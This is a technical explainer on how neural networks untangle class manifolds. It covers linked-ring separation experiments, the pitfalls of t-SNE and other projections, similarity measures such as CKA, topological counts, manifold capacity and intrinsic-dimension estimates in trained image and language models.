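| Start | (cos t, sin t, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) |
| Fold y at zero | (cos t, abs(sin t), 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) |
| Replace y with 1 − y | (cos t, 1 − abs(sin t), 0) | (0, −cos s, sin s) |
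| Fold x, y and z at zero | (abs(cos t), 1 − abs(sin t), 0) | (0, abs(cos s), abs(sin s)) |

At the end, y + z − x is at most 0 on the first ring and at least 1 on the second, so the plane y + z − x = ½ separates them. Each ring has collapsed onto a short arc, with most points of the arc coming from four points of the ring, but the two rings never touch. The folds work by merging points of the same class, which the classifier doesn't need to tell apart. This differs greatly from the drawings in which a network unwinds two curves.

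Practical networks usually have at least one of these ways around the impossibility theorem. A standard transformer has skip connections and attention, and often GELU too. Skip connections are especially powerful. Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, found that they remove the width barrier even if each correction passes through a single neuron. The theorem puts few limits on such networks, except in narrow parts without skip connections. A network that has a way around the theorem may not use it, though.

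### What training finds

To see how trained networks behave, Ren and Lim thickened the Hopf link into two solid rings, sampled 3,000 points from each, and trained networks three units wide. They ran each design 30 times at each depth. The table gives the average percent accuracy on held-out points, with the best run in brackets.

| Depth | Plain ReLU | GELU | ReLU with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
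| 3 | 84.3 (92.8) | 89.3 (92.9) | 97.5 (100) |
| 5 | 77.1 (92.5) | 90.0 (100) | 98.5 (100) |
| 8 | 63.1 (92.6) | 91.1 (100) | 97.5 (100) |

No plain ReLU network got above 92.8% at any depth, as one would expect if it had to misclassify a patch where one ring passes through the other. The theorem rules out a perfect score on the full rings but doesn't predict this number. The average GELU network scored no better than the best plain ones, and at depth 3 none of the 30 GELU runs separated the rings. These networks could fold, but training often failed to make use of it. At depth 20, both designs were close to guessing on average.

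A network can also be wide enough to separate classes without learning to do so. Ren and Lim placed ten pairs of linked three-dimensional spheres in a seven-dimensional space, where the proven minimum width for separating them is eight units per layer. After training, average accuracy was no higher with eight units (86.7%) than with seven (87.9%). It reached 95.4% with 14 units and 99.6% with 35.

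To see how particular networks had solved the task, Ren and Lim followed two linked rings through the best five-layer run of each design. In the plain ReLU network, the smallest distance between the rings fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after the first layer and to zero after the second, so the rings had collided. In the GELU network, the first layer unlinked the rings, leaving them 0.11 apart, and later layers gradually increased the distance to 1.41. Ren and Lim also trained a two-unit ResNet on the disc and ring. Its first block learned a correction close to 2·max(0, −x), which is the fold in the formula above, and several other runs learned similar folds.

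For real images the evidence is much weaker. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim reduced the CIFAR-10 photographs to three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and searched for linked loops. They detected links between deer and dogs in 91% of runs, but between frogs and ships in only 18%. Among networks without skip connections, the best nonmonotone activation scored 90.8% on deer and dogs, and the best monotone one scored 89.6%. On frogs and ships, the scores were 97.9% and 97.8%. In the lay summary, they write that they found tangles "hiding in real photos".

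Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational and say that similarity in meaning may explain part of it, since deer look more like dogs than frogs look like ships. They also stress that they detected the links in three dimensions, not in the full space of 3,072 pixel values. In the full space, any two closed curves that don't touch can be pulled apart, so the loops are linked only in the projection. When they used random three-dimensional projections instead of PCA, 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes had links. Higher-dimensional parts of the classes could still be linked in pixel space, but a search for loops in three dimensions can't detect this.

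## Projections of networks too large to draw

Visualizing a large network raises the same problem that Ren and Lim had with their photographs. To plot the activations of a 100-neuron layer on a page, we have to project them from 100 dimensions down to two, and the projection can create structure or hide it.

Olah worked on these projections in late 2014 as an intern in Google's deep learning research group. His essay *Visualizing MNIST* (October 2014) compared ways of projecting raw images into fewer dimensions. Three months later, *Visualizing Representations* applied these methods to the hidden layers of trained networks.

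### What each method preserves

Olah used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image. He first plotted the brightness of two pixels at a time. A good choice of pixels separated many zeros from many nines, but such successes felt a lot like luck to him. He then turned to methods that use all the pixels at once.

In PCA, the method Ren and Lim used, each axis of the plot is a weighted sum of all the pixels, chosen to spread the points out as much as possible. On MNIST, the first axis puts ones on the left and zeros on the right, but Olah found the whole plot "still not terribly good". PCA is still useful for testing the untangling picture because if a line separates two classes in the plot, a hyperplane separates them in the full space. This follows because a weighted sum of the plot's axes is also a weighted sum of the original coordinates. But as with plots of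 two neurons at a time, classes that overlap in the plot may still be linearly separable in the full space.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) aims to preserve distances. If d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j in the original space and dᵢⱼ is their distance in the plot, MDS moves the points around to minimize

C = Σ (d*ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

Olah compared projecting points onto a plane to joining every pair with a spring of the right length and letting go. The springs can't all relax, because the plane has too little room. It can hold only three points that are all equally far from each other, while ten dimensions can hold eleven, as van der Maaten and Hinton point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008).

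Olah illustrated the difficulty with two pairs of digits. The similar pair lay 4.53 apart, and the very different pair lay 12.0 apart, less than three times as far. Similar digits differ slightly in a great many ways, and the small differences add up. There is also far more space at larger distances. In a plane, a circle of radius 12.0 has seven times the area of one of radius 4.53. In ten dimensions, roughly the number that van der Maaten and Hinton give for the digits, the corresponding ratio of volumes is about 17,000. An image therefore has a huge number of moderately distant neighbours, and a plot that preserves the short distances doesn't have enough room to place them all at the right distance.

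One remedy is Sammon's mapping, which gives short distances more weight by dividing each squared error by d*ᵢⱼ, the original distance between the two points. But with distances as similar as 4.53 and 12.0, the same error counts only 2.6 times as much for the closer pair, and Olah found that the plot hardly changed.

The third method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), gives up on most distances and aims to keep neighbours together. It works as follows:

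1. For each point i, turn the distances to all other points into probabilities, p(j|i) = exp(−d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d*ᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²). Close points get high probabilities and distant ones get almost none.
2. Choose each width σᵢ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50.
3. Average p(j|i) and p(i|j), and divide by the number of points, to get one similarity pᵢⱼ for each pair.
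4. Give each pair of points in the plot a similarity qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), scaled so that all the similarities add up to 1.
5. Move the points to minimize Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

The last formula penalizes a plot heavily for separating neighbours, but only lightly for placing distant points close together. The similarity in step 4 falls off slowly with distance, so moderately distant points can end up far apart in the plot, which opens gaps between clusters.

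t-SNE preserves small contrasts much better. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, Olah's two distances become 31.9 and 33.8, a difference of only 6%, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. This is because the extra factor exp(−1000/2σᵢ²) cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction in step 1. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) note in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that this may help filter out noise. Small random differences spread over hundreds of pixels add roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and that amount cancels in the same way.

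On raw MNIST images, t-SNE grouped the digits into clusters and even arranged the 1s by how far they lean. It could also get stuck, as in one of Olah's plots, where a group of 6s sat between two groups of 0s and kept them apart. He concluded that no method can preserve everything and that PCA, MDS and t-SNE complement each other, with PCA meant to preserve linear structure, MDS global geometry and t-SNE topology. By topology he meant only which points are neighbours, which is much weaker than the topology in his theorems.

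### Did the hidden layer separate the digits?

In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah compared MNIST digits as raw pixels with the same digits as represented by a trained hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units. For each representation, he linked every image to its nearest neighbours and drew the resulting graph. The digit classes were quite tangled in the pixel graph and much more separated in the hidden-layer graph, as the untangling picture predicts.

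But how tangled the raw digits look depends on the method. Olah's t-SNE plot of the pixels had already shown clusters of digits, and van der Maaten and Hinton had separated the digits almost perfectly in a plot of 6,000 raw images. When they gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour, the error rate was 5.75% in the original 784 dimensions and 5.13% in a two-dimensional t-SNE map. Neat clusters in a plot of a hidden layer therefore don't prove that the network untangled anything, since the digits may have been nearly untangled from the start.

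A fair test needs plots of the input and of the same network before training. In 2016, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues made such plots for networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units (*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*). They used MNIST and SVHN, a harder set of photographed house numbers, and ran t-SNE on 2,000 test images at a time. The table gives the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to the same class as the point.

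| What the plot shows | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 89.1% | – |
| Last hidden layer, before training | 83.8% | 20.9% |
| First hidden layer, after training | – | 52.8% |
| Last hidden layer, after training | 98.4% | 67.0% |

The network with random weights left the MNIST digits almost as well separated as they were in the pixels. Rauber and colleagues had expected much worse. Training improved the separation, which agrees with Olah's drawings, but MNIST left little room for improvement. The house numbers are better evidence because the plot's score before training was not far above the 10% expected by chance for ten equally common classes. After training, the last layer separated the classes better than the first.

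The change seems to be gradual only on some tasks. On MNIST, the first hidden layer already separated the digits fairly well, and the later layers mostly tightened the clusters. But Rauber and colleagues started the plot of every layer from the same arrangement of points, which may have made the clusters look more stable than they were.

A messy plot is also weak evidence of tangling. A convolutional network classified 78.7% of the plotted CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, using flat boundaries between classes in its last hidden layer. In the t-SNE plot of that layer, only 53.4% of neighbours shared a class. Rauber and colleagues conclude that clear separation in a plot implies an easy classification task, but that the task can also be easy when the separation is unclear.

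### Surprises

Sutskever and colleagues built a translation model in which one network reads an English sentence word by word and a second network produces the French from the first one's final representation. Olah plotted these representations with t-SNE and found, to his surprise, that sentences mostly clustered by their first word. There was some finer structure, such as smaller groups for sentences whose second word was "I" or "We".

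*Visualizing Representations* offers two explanations. The model is about to produce the first French word at that point, so the representation may emphasize the information used to produce it. Or the first word may be the hardest, because for every later word the model can use what it has just written. The plot fits both explanations equally well, so choosing between them would take another test, such as plotting the representation again after the model has produced a word.

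The plot shows only that the first word has the most influence on which sentences are close together. The representation must still contain information about the rest of the sentence, since the second network needs it to produce the translation. The other words could change the representation slightly, and the second network could amplify those changes.

In the plots that Rauber and colleagues made of the house numbers, each digit unexpectedly formed two clusters instead of one. They looked at the images and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds. The network was separating images by a difference that doesn't matter for reading the number. So they converted the images to outlines, which look the same either way, and retrained. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the ReLU network described above and by 0.65 points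 for a convolutional one.

They could also partly explain one of the clusters. Neuron 460 in the last hidden layer of the convolutional network responded strongly to threes on light backgrounds and to a five that resembled a three. The projection had drawn their attention to the cluster, but they found this explanation by looking at images and at one neuron.

Some of the patterns Olah found reflect the type of neuron, not the data. When he trained a network with only five sigmoid units in its hidden layer and plotted their outputs with PCA, the points formed what looked like a cube seen from an angle. Sigmoid units mostly give values near 0 or 1, so the points gather at the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube and, to a lesser extent, along its edges. ReLU units often give exactly zero, so many points lie at the origin or along an axis, and in the plot they look like spokes, which Olah called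 "spouts". He called these shapes geometric fingerprints and noted that they are much easier to see in layers with few neurons.

Both shapes follow the axes of the neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Neither resembles a smooth sheet that a network has gradually unfolded.

### How t-SNE plots mislead

Olah warned readers that the axes of a t-SNE plot have no real meaning and that the only really meaningful thing is which points are close together. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed how easily people can read more into the plots. Their article appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah helped to create. They ran t-SNE on made-up data whose true shape they knew:

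- **Size:** One cluster was ten times as spread out as another, but the two looked about the same size in the plot. Step 2 above causes this, because it gives every point the same number of neighbours however sparse its surroundings are.
- **Gaps:** Of three clusters with 50 points each, one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this well, while lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.
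- **Noise:** At a perplexity of 2, 500 random points in 100 dimensions formed what looked like dramatic clusters.

Two more of their examples bear on Olah's theorems. In one, a tight ball of points sat in the middle of a much wider one, in 50 dimensions. At a perplexity of 50, the wider ball appeared as a circle around the tight one, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional ring. In the other, the points traced two linked rings in three dimensions, but at low perplexities the plot showed two completely separate loops. A t-SNE plot could therefore show two linked classes as separate.

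Bergam and colleagues later proved that the strength of clusters can't be read from a t-SNE plot. They measured strength with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfectly distinct clusters, and 0 means almost no separation. For any clustered data set, they can construct another with a score as close to zero as they like and the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They add a large constant to all the squared distances, which leaves the possible plots unchanged. This same property helps t-SNE with small contrasts.

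Clusters can also vanish. t-SNE correctly displayed 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions until Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of the data. Because distances in so many dimensions are nearly equal, the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot, though PCA still showed them. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) repeats earlier warnings that the sizes and relative positions of clusters can also mislead in plots made with UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE.

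Plots with coloured classes are still partly reliable despite these results. The algorithm doesn't use the labels, so if nearly all the points in a clump have the same colour, the clump is unlikely to be an accident. The impostor data sets also keep the order of each point's neighbours, so classifying each point by its nearest neighbour's label works as well on them as on the originals. Plots like Olah's can therefore support the claim that a trained layer puts members of a class near each other, but they can't show how far apart the classes are or whether a flat boundary fits between them. Olah conceded in a footnote to *Visualizing MNIST* that slicing off clusters in a drawing isn't quite what a linear classifier does in the original space.

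### A map of networks

Every training run gives a new representation of the same data, even if the network's design stays the same. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah displayed a collection of these representations and wrote that we learn "Not much" from looking at many plots side by side. Each plot showed one particular representation, and the plots were hard to compare. He was not dismissing projections in general, and he went on to propose a way of comparing networks directly.

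The difficulty is that two networks may be essentially the same and still have different activations. For example, two neurons may have swapped places. Olah's solution was to ignore the activations and compare only the distances between data points:

1. Choose a set of inputs, and use the same ones for every network.
2. Record each network's representation of every input.
3. For each network, make a table of the distances between all pairs of inputs.
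4. Flatten each table into one long list. With 1,000 inputs, the list covers 499,500 different pairs.
5. Treat each list as a point, and project all these points onto a plane with t-SNE or a similar method.

Each dot in the final plot represents a whole network. Two dots are close together if their networks represent the same inputs as similar. Geoffrey Hinton named the method meta-SNE.

It assumes that rotating or reflecting a representation, or swapping its neurons, makes no important difference, since none of these changes the distances. This assumption removes the individual neurons from view, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to explain a network neuron by neuron. Changes of scale, on the other hand, do count. A small made-up example shows the effect, with three inputs and four networks that each have two neurons:

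| Network | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Distances (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3, 4, 5 |
| B: A with its neurons swapped | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | 3, 4, 5 |
| C: A with activations doubled | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 8) | 6, 8, 10 |
| D: A with its second neuron dead | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 3, 0, 3 |

Networks A and B have the same list, as Olah intended. But C's list is 7.1 away from A's, while D's is only 4.5 away, even though C is much more like A in what the next layer can do with it. The next layer could undo the doubling in C by halving its weights, but it could not recover the difference between inputs 1 and 3 that D has lost.

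Olah imagined watching a network move across such a map during training. If the network drifted towards others that had failed because of a high learning rate, the researcher would know to lower the rate. The map might also show whether two equally accurate networks do similar things internally. Olah proposed these uses, but the essay reports no discovery made with the map.

### From distance tables to similarity scores

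Comparing tables of distances proved more useful than drawing the map. Olah mentioned in a footnote that neuroscientists might already use similar techniques. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had introduced one in 2008, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two brains, or a brain and a model, using tables of how differently each responds to pairs of stimuli. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) traces the modern measures for deep networks back to RSA, so meta-SNE is better seen as a parallel invention than as their ancestor.

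The best known of these measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues applied to the layers of neural networks in 2019. It starts from a table K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the representations of inputs i and j, meaning the sum of their activations multiplied neuron by neuron. A second network gives a table L for the same inputs. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero,

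CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two flattened tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. This is close to what Olah did, because a centred table of inner products is the centred table of squared distances multiplied by −½. CKA differs mainly in ignoring overall scale. In the example above, it gives C a score of 1 against A, and D a score of 0.64, which is the more sensible order.

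The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes CKA as one of the most widely used ways to compare representations. Researchers use scores like CKA to study how design and training affect what networks learn, and to compare networks with brain recordings.

The scores also have problems, mostly because researchers can compute them only from samples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular way of estimating CKA can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly matching representations when the sample includes only some of the inputs and neurons. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* warns that CKA can also indicate similarity that isn't there, depending on the ratio of neurons to inputs.

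Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no method of estimating CKA from samples can be unbiased, or right on average, in every case. For small samples, they recommend measuring the distance between the two centred tables instead of the angle. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimate. The error shrinks as researchers sample more inputs and neurons, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. Because the measure is a true distance, researchers can also use it to place several networks on one map, which was the purpose of meta-SNE.

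All these scores rely on straight-line distances or inner products, which suit curved manifolds poorly. On a tightly wound spiral, for example, two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* concludes that none of the standard measures suits highly curved manifolds, but the untangling picture is about curved manifolds.

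## Measurements of class manifolds in trained networks

Researchers can avoid the distortions of a drawing by measuring the shape of the data in a layer's full space. They have counted the pieces and holes of class manifolds, worked out how many classes a layer can keep apart, and estimated how many dimensions the data fill.

If the manifold-untangling picture is right, the classes should gradually become easier to separate across the earlier layers. An accurate network could fail this test, but it must have separable classes in its last hidden layer, so finding them there is no evidence for the picture.

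Even there, finding a flat boundary is little evidence of untangling. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are points, a hyperplane can divide the points into any two groups, barring coincidences such as three points on one line. A typical image network takes 150,528 numbers per photograph, so 50,000 photographs are already linearly separable as raw pixels, however we label them. That boundary would be useless on new photographs, so measuring untangling requires more than finding a boundary that fits the sample.

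### Pieces and holes

Betti numbers are counts of a shape's topological features. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ is the number of holes that a loop can go around, and β₂ is the number of enclosed hollows. A disc has one piece and no holes, a ring has one piece and one hole, and a hollow ball has one piece and one hollow.

A data set is a scatter of separate points, so it has as many pieces as points. Persistent homology joins all points within a distance r of each other, fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined (and likewise in higher dimensions), and tracks how the shape changes as r grows. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate pieces when r is below 1. At r = 1 the sides appear, leaving one piece with a hole in the middle. When r reaches about 1.41, the diagonals appear and the triangles fill the hole. Features that last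 over a wide range of r probably belong to the underlying shape, and short-lived ones are probably accidents of sampling.

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, used these counts to follow classes through trained networks. They credit Olah's essay as their inspiration, but thought he had stopped short of the main point, which in their view is that networks change the topology of the data. They built three data sets whose Betti numbers they knew in advance:

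- nine discs, each sitting in one of nine holes in a larger disc
- nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class
- nine nested sets, each with a ball inside a shell inside a larger shell, where the middle shell is in one class and the rest in the other

The networks had four to ten layers, usually with 15 neurons per layer, and used tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU, which is max(x, 0.2x). Naitzat and colleagues trained at least 30 networks of each design. They kept only those that classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

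Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so straight-line distances aren't comparable across layers. Naitzat and colleagues instead measured distance by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and counting steps along these links. They adjusted the number of neighbours and the distance threshold until the method gave the right Betti numbers for the input, then used the same settings in every layer.

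In nearly every network, each class ended up as a single piece without holes. The number of pieces and holes fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, and with tanh it sometimes rose from one layer to the next. The interlocked rings took the most layers to simplify. Deep networks spread the change over more layers than shallow ones, which made most of it in their last few layers.

Naitzat and colleagues suggest that this explains why ReLU outperforms tanh and why depth helps. But every network they compared, including the tanh networks, was almost perfectly accurate. The experiments show that ReLU networks simplify the data in fewer layers, but not that this makes them more accurate.

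### What a falling count means

A network can classify accurately while leaving all nine discs of a class separate, as long as they lie on the same side of the final boundary. The fall in the hidden layers is therefore a real finding about these networks. The fall at the output is less surprising, because Naitzat and colleagues trained the networks until nearly all outputs were close to 0 or 1, which forces each class into a small clump.

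The counts also describe each class separately. A disc has the same Betti numbers inside a ring as beside it, so the counts can't directly show whether two classes are tangled. They do show that the network gathers the scattered parts of a class together, which usually makes the class easier to separate from others.

The counts also probably don't always reflect a change in topology. A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix is a homeomorphism, so it can't change a Betti number. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall in Betti numbers in their tanh networks to rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, for instance, tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, so different points can merge.

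Rounding is a much less plausible explanation for leaky ReLU, which never levels off. Leaky ReLU has a continuous inverse, so a layer from 15 neurons to 15 preserves topology unless its weight matrix has a determinant of exactly zero. Yet the counts clearly fell in these networks too. Most likely, the layers changed the geometry rather than the topology, pressing the pieces so close together, compared with the spacing of the sampled points, that the method linked one piece to the next.

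With real data, nobody knows the correct counts in advance, so they can't be used to choose the scale. For their MNIST test, Naitzat and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers with PCA, then trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to tell zeros from all other digits. The table gives β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the zeros at three distance thresholds.

| Threshold | Nonlinearity | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
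|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3.5 | ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the smallest threshold, the ReLU network turns a very complicated shape into a simple one. At the largest, the zeros are already a single piece, so the network has nothing to simplify. Smaller tests on pulsars, banknotes and faulty motors gave results similar to those on the artificial data. Naitzat and colleagues thought the technology of the time could not handle a full analysis of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

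### How many classes a layer can keep apart

Manifold capacity measures untangling more directly. It builds on an older result about single points. For P random points in N dimensions, each given one of two labels by a coin toss, the probability that a hyperplane through the origin separates the two labels equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. When P = 2N, this is exactly one half. In 100 dimensions, a separating hyperplane almost certainly exists for 150 points, but for 250 points the probability is below one in a thousand. When N is large, the probability drops sharply around P = 2N, so random points have a capacity of 2 points per dimension.

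*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extended this analysis to manifolds of complex shape. Each class now gets a random label as a whole, and the hyperplane has to put all its members on the correct side. The capacity is the largest number of classes per neuron for which this usually works. In three simple cases the answer is known:

- If every class has shrunk to a single point, the capacity is 2, the highest possible value.
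- If a class consists of M points that have nothing in common, it is 2/M.
- If a class fills a flat subspace of D dimensions in a random direction, it is 1/(D + ½).

Researchers can measure capacity by projecting a layer onto n random directions and trying many random labellings of the classes. They find the n at which half the labellings are separable. Capacity is the number of classes divided by this n, so it is higher when fewer directions are needed.

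A network can be accurate without having high capacity. Suppose four classes sit at the corners of a square. A softmax layer can classify them correctly by giving each class a weight vector that points to its own corner. But if the classes are grouped into two pairs of opposite corners, no line separates the pairs.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured capacity in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They used 50 classes at a time and a random sample of 4,096 neurons from each layer. In the raw pixels, capacity was about what it would be for classes of random points, and by the last layers it was about ten times higher. Capacity rose very little across the layers of an untrained network of the same design, and it didn't rise at all in the trained network when they shuffled the images among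 the classes. The increase therefore depends on both training and the real classes.

Capacity rose only modestly through most of the early layers and then considerably near the end, typically after the last block of convolutions. The pattern was even stronger in residual networks. This late rise fits poorly with drawings in which every layer does a similar share of the untangling. Cohen and colleagues warn against concluding that the early layers do little, because capacity depends on several properties that may improve in those layers.

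Two of these are the effective dimension D of a class manifold, roughly the number of directions in which it varies, and its effective radius R, its spread compared with the distance between class centres. Both concern the points that determine where a separating hyperplane must go, so they ignore variation that makes no difference to separation. A later paper from the same line of research, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, gives a simple approximation:

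capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

For the most typical images of each class in AlexNet, the radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8 in the last hidden layer. Classes of random points would have a radius of 1.46, so the pixel classes were hardly better organized than random ones. The dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20. With these round figures, the formula gives a capacity of about 0.02 at the start and 0.13 at the end. The capacity would have reached about 0.08 if only the dimension had changed, and about 0.03 if only the radius had.

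Cohen and colleagues replaced the class manifolds with balls and confirmed that dimension matters more than radius. Balls with the same radius and dimension as the real manifolds had nearly the same capacity. When they let the dimension change but kept the radius at its value for the input pixels, the balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The centres of different classes also became less correlated through the layers of trained networks, which raised capacity further.

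The same study looked at a simpler kind of manifold, made by shifting or shearing a single photograph. The first convolutional layer already did much of the untangling here, as expected, since convolution treats every position in the image alike. The network needed many more layers to reduce the variation among different photographs of a class.

### Fewer dimensions, but still curved

DiCarlo and Cox expected the stages of visual processing to flatten manifolds. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019) by comparing a manifold's intrinsic dimension with the number of dimensions it spans. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the data. A spiral drawn on a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spans two dimensions. If a manifold is flat, the two numbers are equal.

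Their method, called TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold, the probability that μ exceeds some number t is t^−d. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this is true of only one point in 1,024. With N points, the best estimate is

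d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

The formula requires an even spread only over the distance to the second neighbour, so it also works for curved manifolds.

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of representations in 14 image networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven classes. In most of the networks, the estimate rose over the early layers to a peak of 100 or more, then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer, measured on about 2,000 images from all classes, it ranged from about 12 in the best network to about 25 in AlexNet, though these layers have between 512 and 4,096 neurons. Networks with lower estimates in this layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94.

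Two controls link the later fall to learning. In untrained networks, the estimated dimension stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels. It memorized all the training labels, so its training classes were linearly separable in the last hidden layer, but the estimated dimension rose in the second half of the network. Separating the training data therefore doesn't by itself lower the dimension, and the fall has more to do with learning something that applies to new images.

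The manifolds didn't flatten into single sheets. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN gave about 18 dimensions, while it took about 200 principal components to account for 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that networks make classes separable by reducing their dimension, and that flattening may not be a general goal. They note that this disagrees with Brahma, Wu and She's results on small networks and simple data. The gap between the two dimension estimates could come from curvature, or from a class being made of several flat pieces that point in different directions, which would also give it few dimensions locally and many overall.

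The estimated dimension rises in the early layers, but convolutions, ReLU and max pooling can only preserve or reduce a manifold's dimension, so the estimate must have missed some dimensions in the input. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains that if one coordinate of a manifold is stretched enough, a finite sample looks one-dimensional, and a layer that undoes the stretching seems to add dimensions.

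Ansuini and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by brightening each MNIST digit by a large random amount. The estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of digits correctly, and the estimate now rose in the first layers, as it does in large networks. They suggest that early layers remove differences in brightness and contrast that are irrelevant to the class.

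The method also tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the peak values are lower bounds. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), all previous studies found that estimates vary from layer to layer, in both language and image networks. But the early rise can't be a real increase in the dimension of the data.

### Capacity during training and reasoning

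More recent studies measure capacity over the course of training instead of across layers. Chou and colleagues used these measurements to distinguish two ways of learning. In rich learning, the hidden layers change to represent what the task requires. In lazy learning, their weights hardly change from their random starting values, and the network still becomes accurate. Lazy learning fits the untangling picture poorly. A wide random layer can already make a useful boundary possible, so a network can classify well without learning to rearrange its classes very much.

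Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and scaled the network's output to vary how rich the learning was. Accuracy on new images rose during both lazy and rich training, but capacity increased more when learning was richer. They mostly measured the last layer, where accuracy guarantees some separability, but capacity still differed between networks that had learned in different ways. Changes in radius, dimension and alignment also revealed several stages within a single training run.

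Language models compute over many words as well as many layers, so they offer a different kind of test. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had models evaluate nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, got 99.2% of the final answers right when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

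For each step, Chun and colleagues split 256 expressions by whether the correct result of that step was true or false. They measured the capacity of the two groups in one of the model's later layers. Capacity peaked just before the model wrote the result, soon fell back, and peaked again at a lower level when a later step used that result. The pattern also appeared in two other models and in a task about whether applicants met a set of criteria.

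A linear classifier trained on the same activations could still decode the result long after capacity had fallen, so the model had not lost the information. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model separates results clearly only while they are needed, which leaves room for others. If so, untangling in these models is temporary, whereas in the classic picture classes stay separated once the layers have pulled them apart.

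### Recordings from visual cortex

The evidence from brains is less complete. Recordings from monkey IT cortex support the hypothesis that object manifolds are untangled by that stage. Showing how the geometry changes along the way is harder, because researchers must record many neurons in several areas while presenting many objects under many conditions. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues could only predict that brains would show the same changes as their networks, though they wrote that suitable recordings were becoming feasible.

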